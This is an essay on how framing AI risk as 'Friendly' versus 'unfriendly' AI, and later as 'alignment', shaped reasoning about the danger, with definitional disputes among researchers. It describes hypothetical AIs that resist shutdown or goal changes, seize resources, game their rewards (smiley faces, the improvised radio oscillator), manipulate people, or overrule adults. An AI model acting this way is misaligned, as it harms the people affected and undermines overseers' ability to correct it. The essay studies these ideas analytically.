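# How Framing AI Risk as Friendly versus Unfriendly AI Shapes Reasoning about It

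## What Friendly AI and unfriendly AI meant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, used the term "friendly AI" for a very capable AI whose goals lead to outcomes good for humanity. Unfriendly AI is a very capable AI that does not aim at humane goals, whether or not it is hostile. From 2001, the first people to organise around the dangers of advanced AI used these terms to describe the problem. They expected that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and they thought humanity's future depended on whether it was friendly or unfriendly. Researchers began replacing the terms with "alignment" around 2015, but the founding arguments about AI risk use the older vocabulary. That vocabulary may also have shaped how people judged the danger and what they thought should be done about it. This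 would be an effect of framing, which means presenting a matter so that some of its features, causes or remedies stand out over others.

### The Singularity Institute and *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky wrote the founding texts at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute meant to build things in its early years, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Flare, a programming language intended to help create a superhuman AI, among its first projects. The institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and the investor Peter Thiel became a donor. LessWrong, the discussion site that hosted much of the early debate, opened in 2009. People outside these circles often found the ideas hard to believe. The interviewer in Scientific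 American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* counts Yudkowsky among the smart people whose beliefs he finds preposterous.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, tries to show how programmers could design a benevolent AI that would stay benevolent while it rewrote its own code. Most of the nearly book-length text concerns the architecture of goals. Yudkowsky divides the work into content, acquisition and structure. Content means getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition means building an AI that can learn what Friendliness is, and structure means building one that wants to learn it. He thought that only structure was unique to Friendly AI, and that arguing over content was great fun but worse than useless without the rest. Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, he reasoned, and an AI with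 a sound structure would help to find and correct mistakes in its own values instead of carrying them along as it grew more powerful.

Yudkowsky deliberately designed for severe conditions. He points out that a cautious forecaster would assume that AI improves slowly and that someone can always shut it down, but an engineer who wants a bridge to stand assumes heavier traffic than anyone expects. He therefore planned for an AI that goes from human level to superintelligence within weeks or hours, has its own advanced technology, and has programmers who make basic philosophical errors. An AI that stayed Friendly under those conditions would presumably stay Friendly if it ran a city's traffic lights, but success with traffic lights would not show that an AI could handle the severe conditions. He assumed rapid improvement partly as a safety margin and partly because he thought it was the most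 likely scenario.

### What the terms covered

In 2001 Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe behaviour, namely "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world, whatever mechanism produced those actions. He denied that a Friendly AI had to copy the human instinct for friendship. He capitalised the F, even in "unFriendly", to mark a technical sense. He considered the killer machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2* obviously unFriendly, along with most AIs that kill a person, though he allowed for exceptions such as an AI acting like a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a dying patient who has asked for it. For harder cases he relied on what each individual wants. An AI with "volition-based Friendliness" would avoid causing pain, death or alteration that those affected had not chosen, and would try to fulfil the requests of sentient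 beings.

Yudkowsky (2004) gave a more elaborate answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which uses the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one containing a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but defeat his volition, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would want if he knew the facts. Under the proposal, a Friendly AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they scatter or contradict each other. It would need much stronger agreement to impose something on the world than to prevent something. Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", what people are, from "humane", what they, being human, wish they were. Later definitions of Friendly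 AI use "humane" in that sense.

So "Friendly" came to stand for a considerably different goal within three years. Yudkowsky was already uneasy about the term "AI" as well. He opens the 2004 essay by warning that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate than "Artificial Intelligence". An optimisation process is anything that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others.

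A chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) brought the idea to a wider readership. Yudkowsky announced the draft to a mailing list in June 2006 as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, in a message that Hibbard (2006) quotes. The draft differs in emphasis from the 2001 text, and begins by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it (Yudkowsky, 2006). He expects a disaster to come from researchers who assemble working algorithms without knowing why they work, and who believe the result will be friendly because they have no clear picture of what friendliness would take. In his account, humanity could survive the researchers' ignorance if they knew they were ignorant, but their mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly opens "an obvious path to global catastrophe".

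Much of the early part of the draft explains why intelligent people would hold such a belief. Humans evolved to predict other humans by imagining themselves in their place, and they do the same with things that are not human. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment in which Barrett and Keil told people stories about a superintelligent computer named Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. Participants still used strongly humanlike terms when they retold the stories and answered questions, though less so than participants who heard the same stories about God. The result fits his point that people can picture a powerful mind as humanlike even when this contradicts their stated beliefs. It does not show whether calling such a mind "friendly" makes the habit better or worse.

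Definitions of unfriendly AI do not quite agree. Yudkowsky's later entry, *Friendly AI*, describes it as an AI that is specifically not targeting humane objectives. LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a powerful process that "optimizes for extremely harmful outcomes". Taken literally, that would make harm the goal, although the entry also explains that such an AI could destroy humanity as a side effect of doing something else. Yudkowsky's wording better reflects what people in the debate usually meant.

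Both entries also allow for things that are neither Friendly nor unfriendly. LessWrong's examples include AIs too weak to count as superintelligences, an "oracle" whose effects depend on how its operators use it, and a "Proto-Friendly" system that is dangerous now but will eventually make itself Friendly. Yudkowsky adds a rock and a genie that considers only short-term objectives.

Contributors to the LessWrong wiki argued on a talk page over the sentence that defined a Friendly AI as one with a positive effect on humanity. One of them imagined an AI that tosses a fair coin, destroys humanity on heads or solves an outstanding mathematical conjecture on tails, and then destroys itself. The effect is positive if the coin lands tails, yet nobody would want to call the machine Friendly. Vladimir Nesov, who had defended the sentence, replied that one judges a system by what one expects of it beforehand,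 and that the coin-tosser is bad on balance. His opponent answered that this conceded the point. On either view, luck does not make an AI Friendly. The term describes a design that gives people good reason to expect a good result, and a builder can fall short of it even if no catastrophe has happened yet.

### The ideas beneath the pair

The people who used the terms Friendly AI and unfriendly AI rejected the ideas that AI would improve slowly, pick up decent values as it learned, or stay within the limits of its task. A reader who expects any of these has little reason to sort future machines into the two categories.

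The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarise his proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then see further ways to improve, and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky's chapter compares the process to the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. If each improvement makes r further improvements possible on average, one initial improvement yields 1 + r + r² + … improvements in all. If r is 0.9994, the sum comes to about 1,667 and the process dies out. If r is 1.0006, the sum has no limit. Because such a small difference in r determines whether the process dies out, steady progress beforehand would be poor evidence that no jump was coming.

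However, the arithmetic does not show which side of the line AI research falls on, and it keeps r fixed, although improvements might become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Floridi objects that the process would never start, because he considers true AI utterly implausible. The explosion mattered to the Friendly AI programme chiefly because it would leave no second chance to get a machine's goals right. If a machine can go from manageable to overwhelming in days, its builders have to settle its goals beforehand.

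The orthogonality thesis, as later writers call it, holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding ways to achieve goals, and that skill does not determine which goals to pursue. Yudkowsky's chapter illustrates this with the bug-eyed monsters on old science-fiction magazine covers, which carry off human women in torn dresses. An illustrator might defend the picture by saying that advanced insects would re-engineer themselves to prefer soft skin to hard shells. Yudkowsky answers that perhaps they could, but an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want the change. Similarly, an AI that could understand human morality and rewrite its own goals would still need a motive to adopt that morality.

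When the economist Bryan Caplan doubted the case for worrying about AI, Yudkowsky asked him which of its steps he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the thesis too full of jargon to judge. The most important piece of that jargon is moral internalism, the view that anyone who truly grasps what is right is thereby moved to do it. Yudkowsky's statement of the thesis includes a denial of this view. If internalism were true and there were moral truths for a machine to discover, a sufficiently intelligent AI would become good by learning ethics, and unfriendly superintelligences would be rare or impossible. The thesis is also weaker than it sometimes looks, because it claims only that a brilliant machine with inhuman goals could exist. The claim that most possible superintelligences would have such goals is a further one, with its own difficulties.

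The remaining idea is instrumental convergence, which means that very different goals lead to many of the same subgoals. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has a reason to acquire metal, and then any other matter it can convert, because more material means more paperclips. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would mean fewer paperclips. An AI set to calculate digits of pi would have the same reasons to gather resources and keep running. Neither AI needs malice to act this way. In the statement that Caplan reprints, Yudkowsky says that the maximiser does not hate people, but that they consist of atoms it could use, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips.

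Earlier texts contain the same idea without the label. In 2001 Yudkowsky discussed an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and turns the whole Solar System into computing equipment to do it. In 2004 he described an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the Solar System with tiny smiley faces, and another that does much the same with records of its own reward. The paperclip example can obscure how such a mistake could happen, because no sane person would ask for a universe of paperclips. But a programmer might well ask for smiles, test the program, see people smiling and conclude that the AI was friendly.

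How strongly the argument applies depends on the AI's goal. The subgoals follow if more resources and time always help the AI, as they do a maximiser. A machine with a small task and a short horizon gains little from seizing metal, which is why Yudkowsky could count his short-sighted genie as neither Friendly nor unfriendly.

### A thing to build and a thing to prevent

People who shared all these premises still described the problem in two ways, often in the same text. They said that humanity needs to secure a Friendly AI, and that it needs to avoid an unfriendly one.

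*Creating Friendly AI* mostly presents the problem as one of building something. Yudkowsky hopes for a machine, which he calls a Transition Guide, that would develop dangerous technologies safely and see humanity through to whatever comes afterwards, and he writes of a future without involuntary death or pain. But he turns to prevention in the chapters on policy. He adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and says that most forms of unfriendly AI would be "Bangs", Bostrom's term for the sudden kind. Bostrom lists eleven Bangs in order of probability and ranks "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth.

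Yudkowsky's 2004 essay compares the difficulty of building Friendly and unfriendly AI. To build a Friendly AI, he and his colleagues have to keep a goal stable in a machine that modifies itself, choose something good for the machine to do, and find a form of goal that does not wipe out the species by default. He calls the last the hard part. Someone could wipe out the species just by trying things until a self-improving program works, without necessarily understanding why it works. More computing power makes that easier but doesn't make Friendliness easier to achieve, so his project has to finish before somebody else succeeds by luck and brute force.

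The institute also described its purpose in both ways. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write that it aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. MIRI's web version of the same document repeats that aim, then refers to raising the probability that the arrival of AI "turns out positive". Avoiding a catastrophe is different from securing a positive outcome, but the document does not mention the difference.

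In October 2009 Zack M. Davis suggested merging the LessWrong wiki's separate articles on Friendly and unfriendly AI, because the concepts differed only by a negation and it was hard to explain one without the other. Nesov restored the separate article the next day. He wrote on the talk page that the concepts "answer different questions". He thought an article on Friendly AI should explain what it takes to make an AI Friendly, while an article on unfriendly AI should explain why an arbitrary AI is dangerous, and he saw little overlap between the two.

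Davis was right about the words, and Nesov was right about the subject. If nobody builds a superintelligence, humanity avoids an unfriendly AI but doesn't get a Friendly one. The two aims coincide only if somebody is going to build such a machine, so that the only way to prevent an unfriendly AI is to build a Friendly one first. Yudkowsky assumed this in 2001 because he did not believe the world could hold the technology back. Someone who doubts that assumption can accept everything he says about paperclips and still not want his project.

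### Two kinds of framing

Researchers who study framing distinguish between equivalence framing and emphasis framing. Equivalence framing puts the same facts in different words. A surgeon can tell patients that 90 in 100 survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die of it. A patient who would agree after hearing one version but refuse after hearing the other is responding to the wording. Emphasis framing highlights different facts. A newspaper can report a planned march by an extremist group as a story about free speech or as one about public safety. Both stories may be accurate, and readers may reasonably form different opinions because each story gives them different facts to consider.

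In the surgeon's case, one term is the negation of the other. The same would be true of Friendly and unfriendly AI only if a superintelligence were certain to arrive and certain to be one or the other. A 30 per cent chance of a Friendly AI would then be the same forecast as a 70 per cent chance of an unfriendly one. Suppose instead that there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody builds a superintelligence, a 10 per cent chance of a Friendly one and a 30 per cent chance of an unfriendly one. The chance of avoiding an unfriendly AI is then 70 per cent, while the chance of securing a Friendly AI is 10 per cent. Someone who reports only one of these figures leaves out information that the listener would have got from the other.

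"Friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" are mainly a case of emphasis framing. Talk of securing a Friendly AI draws attention to the design problem and how much there is to gain, while talk of avoiding an unfriendly one draws attention to the ways an ordinary project could end in disaster. Different answers to equivalent wordings indicate a reasoning error, but people who change their minds after an emphasis frame may simply have learned or remembered something relevant. Nobody appears to have run an experiment comparing the Friendly and unfriendly versions, so any claim about their effect on opinion has to rely on what participants in the debate argued or on experiments with other wordings.

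## What the word friendly suggests, and why alignment replaced it

In ordinary English, "unfriendly" means more than "not friendly". A friendly person likes other people and wishes them well, while an unfriendly person is cold at best and often hostile. A calculator is neither friendly nor unfriendly. The technical term "unfriendly AI" does not require hostility, so a reader who goes by the everyday meaning will expect malice and may overlook indifference.

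### Malice and indifference

Someone who thinks the danger is a hostile machine will ask why a machine would come to hate people. Since there is no obvious reason it would, they may sensibly conclude that there is little to fear. Someone who thinks the danger is an indifferent machine will ask what goal it has and whether pursuing that goal would harm people. A machine's polite and helpful manner is good evidence that it doesn't hate people, but much weaker evidence about what it would do with far more power.

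Yudkowsky illustrated indifference in 2001 with an AI that controls a city's traffic. A Friendly AI reduces congestion because people want to arrive on time, so it has a reason to stop when reducing congestion would hurt them. An AI that treated congestion as bad in itself might run over pedestrians to speed up traffic, because it had never considered that this was bad. It need not rank cars above people, since it would never have compared the two.

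Yudkowsky spent a long chapter warning readers against picturing AI as human. A man punched in the nose feels his blood race and clenches his fists before he has thought about it. A young AI might merely note the punch and decide to stand somewhere else next time. Humans retaliate by instinct because retaliation discouraged their ancestors' attackers, and an AI without that history would have to work out the idea of retaliating for itself. Yudkowsky made much the same point about rebellion, a word that suggests hidden resentment. He thought an AI might exterminate humanity, but he guaranteed that it would not first make a speech saying that humans had had their time.

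He thought Hollywood had taught people to worry about the wrong things. People imagined AIs as slaves who might revolt, allies who might betray them, or friends whose friendship might not last, all of which assume a human mind. *What is Friendly AI?*, an early introduction to the subject, compares guarding against an AI's hostility to charging at a door you believe is locked and finding it open. It also warns against assuming that an AI will have kindly human traits.

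Yudkowsky's vocabulary conflicted with these warnings. In his abstract, he asks whether an AI's actions will be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and only the middle pair mentions indifference. The glossary describes Friendliness intuitively as "nice, rather than malicious", and he calls the people who would build such a machine "Friendship programmers". Someone who only looked up the term would have found the contrast between niceness and malice that he argues against in the chapters.

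A few online comments record people's trouble with the term. An editor on Wikipedia's *Talk:Friendly artificial intelligence* wanted to rename an article then called "Friendliness Theory" because readers would expect a general psychological theory about friendliness. In the comments on the LessWrong post *What I Think, If Not Why*, somebody described Yudkowsky's project as an attempt to give an AI a "love". The commenter understood that the AI was supposed to follow a process that considers what many people want, but replied that a love for the results of such a process is still a love, and still Yudkowsky's. The commenter was using an emotional word to make a serious objection about whose preferences would win. In July 2025, a commenter called Sniffnoy recalled under *Alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, that the technical meanings of "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI"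 were fairly different from the plain ones and that this confused people.

These anecdotes don't show how many readers made this mistake. People also assumed malice for reasons unrelated to the word. In a 2014 discussion on the website Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that stories of AI disaster project the psychology of a domineering male onto intelligence. His complaint was not about the term "Friendly AI". It is a good objection to stories about machines that crave power for its own sake, but it does not apply to the traffic controller. The word probably reinforced a habit that films and ordinary human psychology had already formed.

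### How "alignment" took over

The idea behind alignment is older than the name. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. People also already spoke of aligning interests, incentives and car wheels. In Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, the linguist Mark Liberman points to a 1976 article by the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt, who applied the term "aligning actions" to the apologies, excuses and disclaimers people use to repair a gap between their conduct and what their culture expects. Liberman thinks this is the same sense as in "AI alignment", although he found no sign that Yudkowsky knew of their work.

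Two texts from the end of 2014 brought the language of alignment into the debate about advanced AI. On 14 November, Edge published *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's leading textbook. Russell (2014) said that his main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. The utility function that a designer gives a machine, which measures how desirable each outcome is, "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". A machine that is very good at making decisions would then be very good at bringing about the wrong outcome. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford presented this passage as a description of its own position. Another essay on Edge uses paperclips to make the same point, and distinguishes being better at making decisions from making better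 decisions.

MIRI released its new research agenda on 23 December, less than six weeks after Russell's comment, and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The paper asks how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

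The agenda reads differently from *Creating Friendly AI*. In one of its examples, an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002, a search algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant. The example makes indifference easy to grasp, because nobody would suspect the algorithm of malice or expect it to have been kind. Soares and Fallenstein also warn that there is no reason to expect artificial agents to lust for power, or to be fair or compassionate.

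The older vocabulary took a while to disappear. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, used another name for the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals. He still wrote "Unfriendly AI" in the exchange Caplan published in March 2016, though he gave a Stanford talk on "the AI alignment problem" that year. LessWrong's old entry on Friendly AI dates the change to around 2015. The AAAI conference, one of the main academic meetings on AI, announced a special track on AI alignment for 2026.

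Accounts differ on who proposed the word "alignment". Sniffnoy believed it came from Yudkowsky or somebody in his circle, but did not know who. Liberman called this account "certainly true", but he supported it with Yudkowsky's 2016 talk, which came after both 2014 texts. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, credits Russell with the name "Value Alignment Problem". Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who did much to define the term, thinks he first saw "aligned" in MIRI's agenda. He had been calling his subject "AI control", and says he switched to "AI alignment" in 2017 after Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested it.

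These people may be remembering different events, since different people could have coined Russell's "value alignment", MIRI's "aligned with human interests" and the shorter "AI alignment". The dates do not show that MIRI took the word from Russell. A technical agenda can take more than six weeks to write, so Soares and Fallenstein may well have chosen their title before his comment appeared.

They also give different reasons for the change. Sniffnoy attributes it to the confusion over "friendly". Christiano says that the new name was meant to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, and that some people had misgivings about "control". Wei Dai, a computer engineer and early participant in these debates, remembers MIRI replacing "Friendliness" with "alignment" as an apparently exact synonym. If Dai is right, MIRI wanted a better word for the same problem, whereas on Christiano's account the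 new word suggested a narrower problem from the start.

### Aligned with whom?

"Friendly" describes the AI itself, while "aligned" describes how the AI's goals relate to something else. "Misaligned" is also milder than "unfriendly" because it doesn't imply ill will, as with a misaligned wheel that wears out a tyre. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk he gave at Google as MIRI's director, could therefore present the problem as one of badly specified objectives. In MIRI's copy of the talk, he explains that if a machine manipulates people, it does so by executing the code that programmers wrote, and there is no "ghost in the machine".

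The word "alignment" also has associations. In the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, each character has an "alignment", which can be good or evil, and Liberman suspects that the game helped spread the word. A technology worker who commented on his post remembered that when she raised a concern with a manager, the reply was "I am totally aligned with you", which gave her a warm feeling. But "alignment" is much less likely than "friendly" to make anyone think of a machine's emotions.

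It is harder to say what an AI should be aligned with. Russell named the values of the human race, Soares and Fallenstein human interests, and Soares in 2017 the goals of the AI's operators. These can conflict badly. An operator might want to rig an election, and an AI aligned with that goal would work against most of the people it affected. Soares and Fallenstein's short form, "aligned", omits what the AI is aligned with, so two people can use it without noticing that they have different beneficiaries in mind.

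A commenter on *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a LessWrong thread about Russell's phrase, argued that an AI cannot be aligned with two people whose values diverge. The commenter added that nobody could prove a machine is aligned with human beings, because "human being", like "baldness", has no mathematical definition. This is a strong objection to perfect agreement with everybody, but a weaker one to a compromise or to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, in which the AI acts only where people's considered wishes agree. Under Liberman's first post, a reader complained that talk of aligning AI systems distracts from the humans who deploy them, who in his opinion are the ones that need aligning.

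Russell found that "value" could mislead people as well. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says the most common misunderstanding of his work is that he wants to install a single ideal value system of his own design. People ask him "Whose values are you going to put in?" He blames the word's two meanings. In ordinary speech, values are what people use to settle moral dilemmas. Russell uses the word as economists and AI researchers do, to mean roughly how desirable something is, whether it is a pizza or paradise. This distinction answers the charge that he wants to impose his own morality, but the question of whose values to put in remains, because people's preferences also conflict, and a machine that serves many people has to give some of them less than they want.

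### The dispute over Christiano's definition

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, answered "with whom" by defining alignment relative to an operator. An AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants. Suppose an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned AI can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, make a moral error or even build an unaligned AI by mistake.

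Christiano admitted that his definition of alignment was extremely imprecise. It relies on what a machine is "trying" to do, and it is unclear how to apply this to software. He thinks it is a mistake to say that a system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet people do not generally try to have as many as possible. The word "alignment" avoids the emotional suggestions of "friendly", but its best-known definition still depends on the machine's motives.

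Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the definition because it separates giving an AI the right motivation from making the AI competent enough to act on it. He thought motivation was the urgent problem. An AI that is trying to help will sometimes fail, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction.

Dai objected that Christiano had moved urgent problems outside his definition of alignment. An AI might sincerely try to help people and still give them so much power, so quickly, that their moral judgement could not keep up. While trying to work out what is good for them, it might find moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai did not want to call these mere failures of competence if that implied they could wait. MIRI used "alignment" more broadly, to cover research on how to develop advanced AI so that running it has good outcomes in the real world. Dai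 worried that if Christiano called alignment the most urgent problem in the world, listeners who knew MIRI's usage would think he was endorsing work on a much longer list of problems.

Christiano replied that this broad definition was "extremely bad". Nearly everyone who works on AI thinks their work will help it produce good outcomes, so the definition would include AI ethics and even some research on making AI more capable. He thought MIRI's 2014 definition described much the same research goal as his. He conceded to Dai that he should not have used a definition to suggest which problems were less urgent.

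Dai's historical argument seems stronger. The 2014 agenda includes the question of how to specify beneficial goals, and Friendliness had included the question of what people would want on reflection. But Christiano is right that a term covering everything that makes AI turn out well doesn't help much in dividing up research. He has not always used the narrow sense himself. *AI alignment topics*, his undated note about funding, defines alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". By the time he spoke to the podcast AXRP (2021), he was using the more specific term "intent alignment" for an AI that is trying to do what people want.

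How someone defines alignment can change what their risk estimate covers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the interviewer says Christiano's 10 per cent estimate is lower than many other people's. Christiano replies that he defines the alignment problem slightly narrowly, and that his figure leaves out most of what people normally worry about. It covers the case where people try to build an AI that does what they want, but the AI turns out not even to be trying to do so. He expects his estimate would still be lower than the pessimists' after adjusting for this difference, but a reader who took it as his estimate of all AI risk would be misled.

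A contributor to LessWrong later proposed separate names for the two halves of the subject. "Aimability" would mean creating AI systems that do what their developer, owner or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" would mean working out which goals lead to the best outcomes. Yudkowsky had drawn a similar distinction in 2001 between the content of Friendliness and its structure. The proposer compares alignment today to a field that groups the engineers who build car engines with the people who decide where to drive. The proposer argues that most technical work on alignment is about aimability, and that without a word for goalcraft, researchers will drift towards problems where they can quickly improve a measurement and publish a paper. Informal Twitter polls split about evenly over what "alignment" means, which supports the claim that people are confused, although the polls reached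 only whoever happened to see them.

The two halves may be harder to separate than an engine and a destination. If an AI can change what its user wants, as Dai feared, it can satisfy the user's wishes by altering them, so somebody has to decide which changes are acceptable before the AI can be aimed properly. One reader of the proposal preferred to distinguish "technical" from "game-theoretic" alignment, arguing that rival visions of society will persist whatever AI researchers do. The call for the AAAI track still groups research on controlling very capable systems under one heading with research on how the people affected can help choose the values that AI systems follow.

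### AI that cares about people

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, revived something like the older idea in August 2025. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he argued that people will not be able to keep control of machines much smarter than themselves by trying to stay dominant. He could think of only one case of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one control it, a mother and her baby. He therefore wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people even after becoming more powerful than they are. He said he did not know how to do this technically.

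Yudkowsky had also rejected controlling an AI against its will. In 2001 he wrote that Friendliness should have the reliability of "a living, Friendly will" rather than "bureaucratic obedience", and that if an AI stopped wanting to be Friendly, its makers had already lost. But Hinton models his proposal on a human instinct, which Yudkowsky had thought unnecessary. Evolution gave mothers their attachment to their babies, but a machine will have it only if developers find a way to build it in. Hinton accepts this, so his comparison describes a result worth having but doesn't show that anyone can achieve it.

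Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, thought Hinton had framed the matter wrongly. She called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly chief executive of OpenAI, preferred to build cooperative relationships between people and AI rather than instil human values in machines. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own, in which designers would hardwire AI to pursue only the goals people give it, within limits such as empathy and submission to humans.

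LeCun's two limits can conflict, and so can the two halves of Hinton's comparison. A baby influences its mother by crying, but a good mother often overrules it for its own sake, such as when she decides its bedtime. An AI with maternal instincts might treat adults the same way. It would be friendly in the everyday sense, and perhaps in Yudkowsky's, but by Christiano's definition it would not be aligned with the people it overruled.

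## How a two-way division affects estimates of danger

Sorting superintelligences into Friendly and unfriendly ones can lead to a short argument for pessimism. Every superintelligence is one or the other, the argument goes, and Friendly ones make up a tiny part of everything people could build, so the result will be a disaster unless somebody aims for Friendliness and achieves it. But the argument also requires reasons to think that the range of possible minds is a guide to which one people will actually build, and that everything short of success is equally bad.

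### A small target

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny dot because they share one brain architecture. Around the dot is a region of smarter beings who would still be people in our sense, then a region of whatever those beings might grow into, and beyond that everything else. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, so he thinks "AI" is about as useful a category as "non-ducks".

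LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* concludes that a random artificial general intelligence (AGI) is very unlikely to maximise human values, because they have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest computer program that specified them would be long. For example, if an exact specification of human values took 1,000 bits, 1,000 coin tosses would match it with a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits.

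But people don't build AI by choosing designs at random. A commenter in a LessWrong thread, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, compared optimists to people who believe their lottery ticket will win, and described the problem as "big space, small target, poor aim". "Poor aim" matters most, because a small target tells us little about the chance of hitting it until we know how good the aim is. Other commenters objected that "the vast majority of minds" means nothing without a rule for weighting each mind, and that minds which people or evolution are likely to produce should get more weight.

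In a discussion that MinibearRex opened with *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a user called wedrifid applied this to an AI that tortures simulated people. Wedrifid argued that the probability of such an AI has almost nothing to do with its share of the space of possible minds, because it would exist only if someone built it deliberately or made a small mistake while trying to build a Friendly AI.

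Yudkowsky warned against inferring too much from the map of possible minds. A trillion bits or fewer could specify about two to the trillionth power minds, so a claim that all of them do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true. He wanted people to ask how a particular mind's makeup leads to its behaviour. His advice implies that an estimate of danger should rest mostly on how developers make and test AI systems. The map gives a good reason not to expect human values to arise by accident, but it doesn't give a probability of disaster.

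### Why a small error might ruin everything

Complexity alone doesn't make errors disastrous. A coastline is complex, yet most ships can get home using a chart with a few mistakes in it. Arbital's *Complexity of value* defends only the claim that human values have no short description. It cites the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things people value for their own sake, several of which seem hard to define in code. It also acknowledges that nobody can establish the claim for certain without first settling what makes something valuable.

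Yudkowsky also claims, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), that losing a single component of human value can be enough to ruin the future. He imagines a mind with nearly all of human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether the third mind is possible. He claims that more than one kind of loss would ruin the future, not that every loss would.

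Estimates of danger depend on how the components of value combine. Suppose, for illustration, that a good future has five components and that each has an independent 80 per cent chance of surviving in an AI's goals. If the future's value is the average of the five, its expected value is 0.8. If losing any one of them reduces the whole to nothing, the expected value is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and with twenty components it falls to about 0.01. Yudkowsky's examples support this second assumption for boredom and consciousness, but it is harder to believe that losing a sense of humour, say, would leave a civilisation worthless.

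He anticipates the reply that he is being parochial. He has no objection to a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand, and says the future will look like that if things go right. But he argues that people who welcome such a galaxy are still relying on their own values, such as sentience, variety and freedom, and that a machine won't have those values unless someone gives them to it. He argues that even boredom isn't universal, because most goal-driven machines would explore only as much as was useful for their goals, and then repeat the best option they had found.

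The economist Robin Hanson had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values. Yudkowsky replied that humans judge evolution's path by the values it gave them, so of course they find the result fortunate. This explains why the result seems lucky, but it doesn't settle whether other processes would produce values that humans could respect. One commenter gave evolved aliens a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of humanlike boredom and a low chance of a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximiser, the commenter put the chance of something like pleasure and pain at medium and the other two at low.

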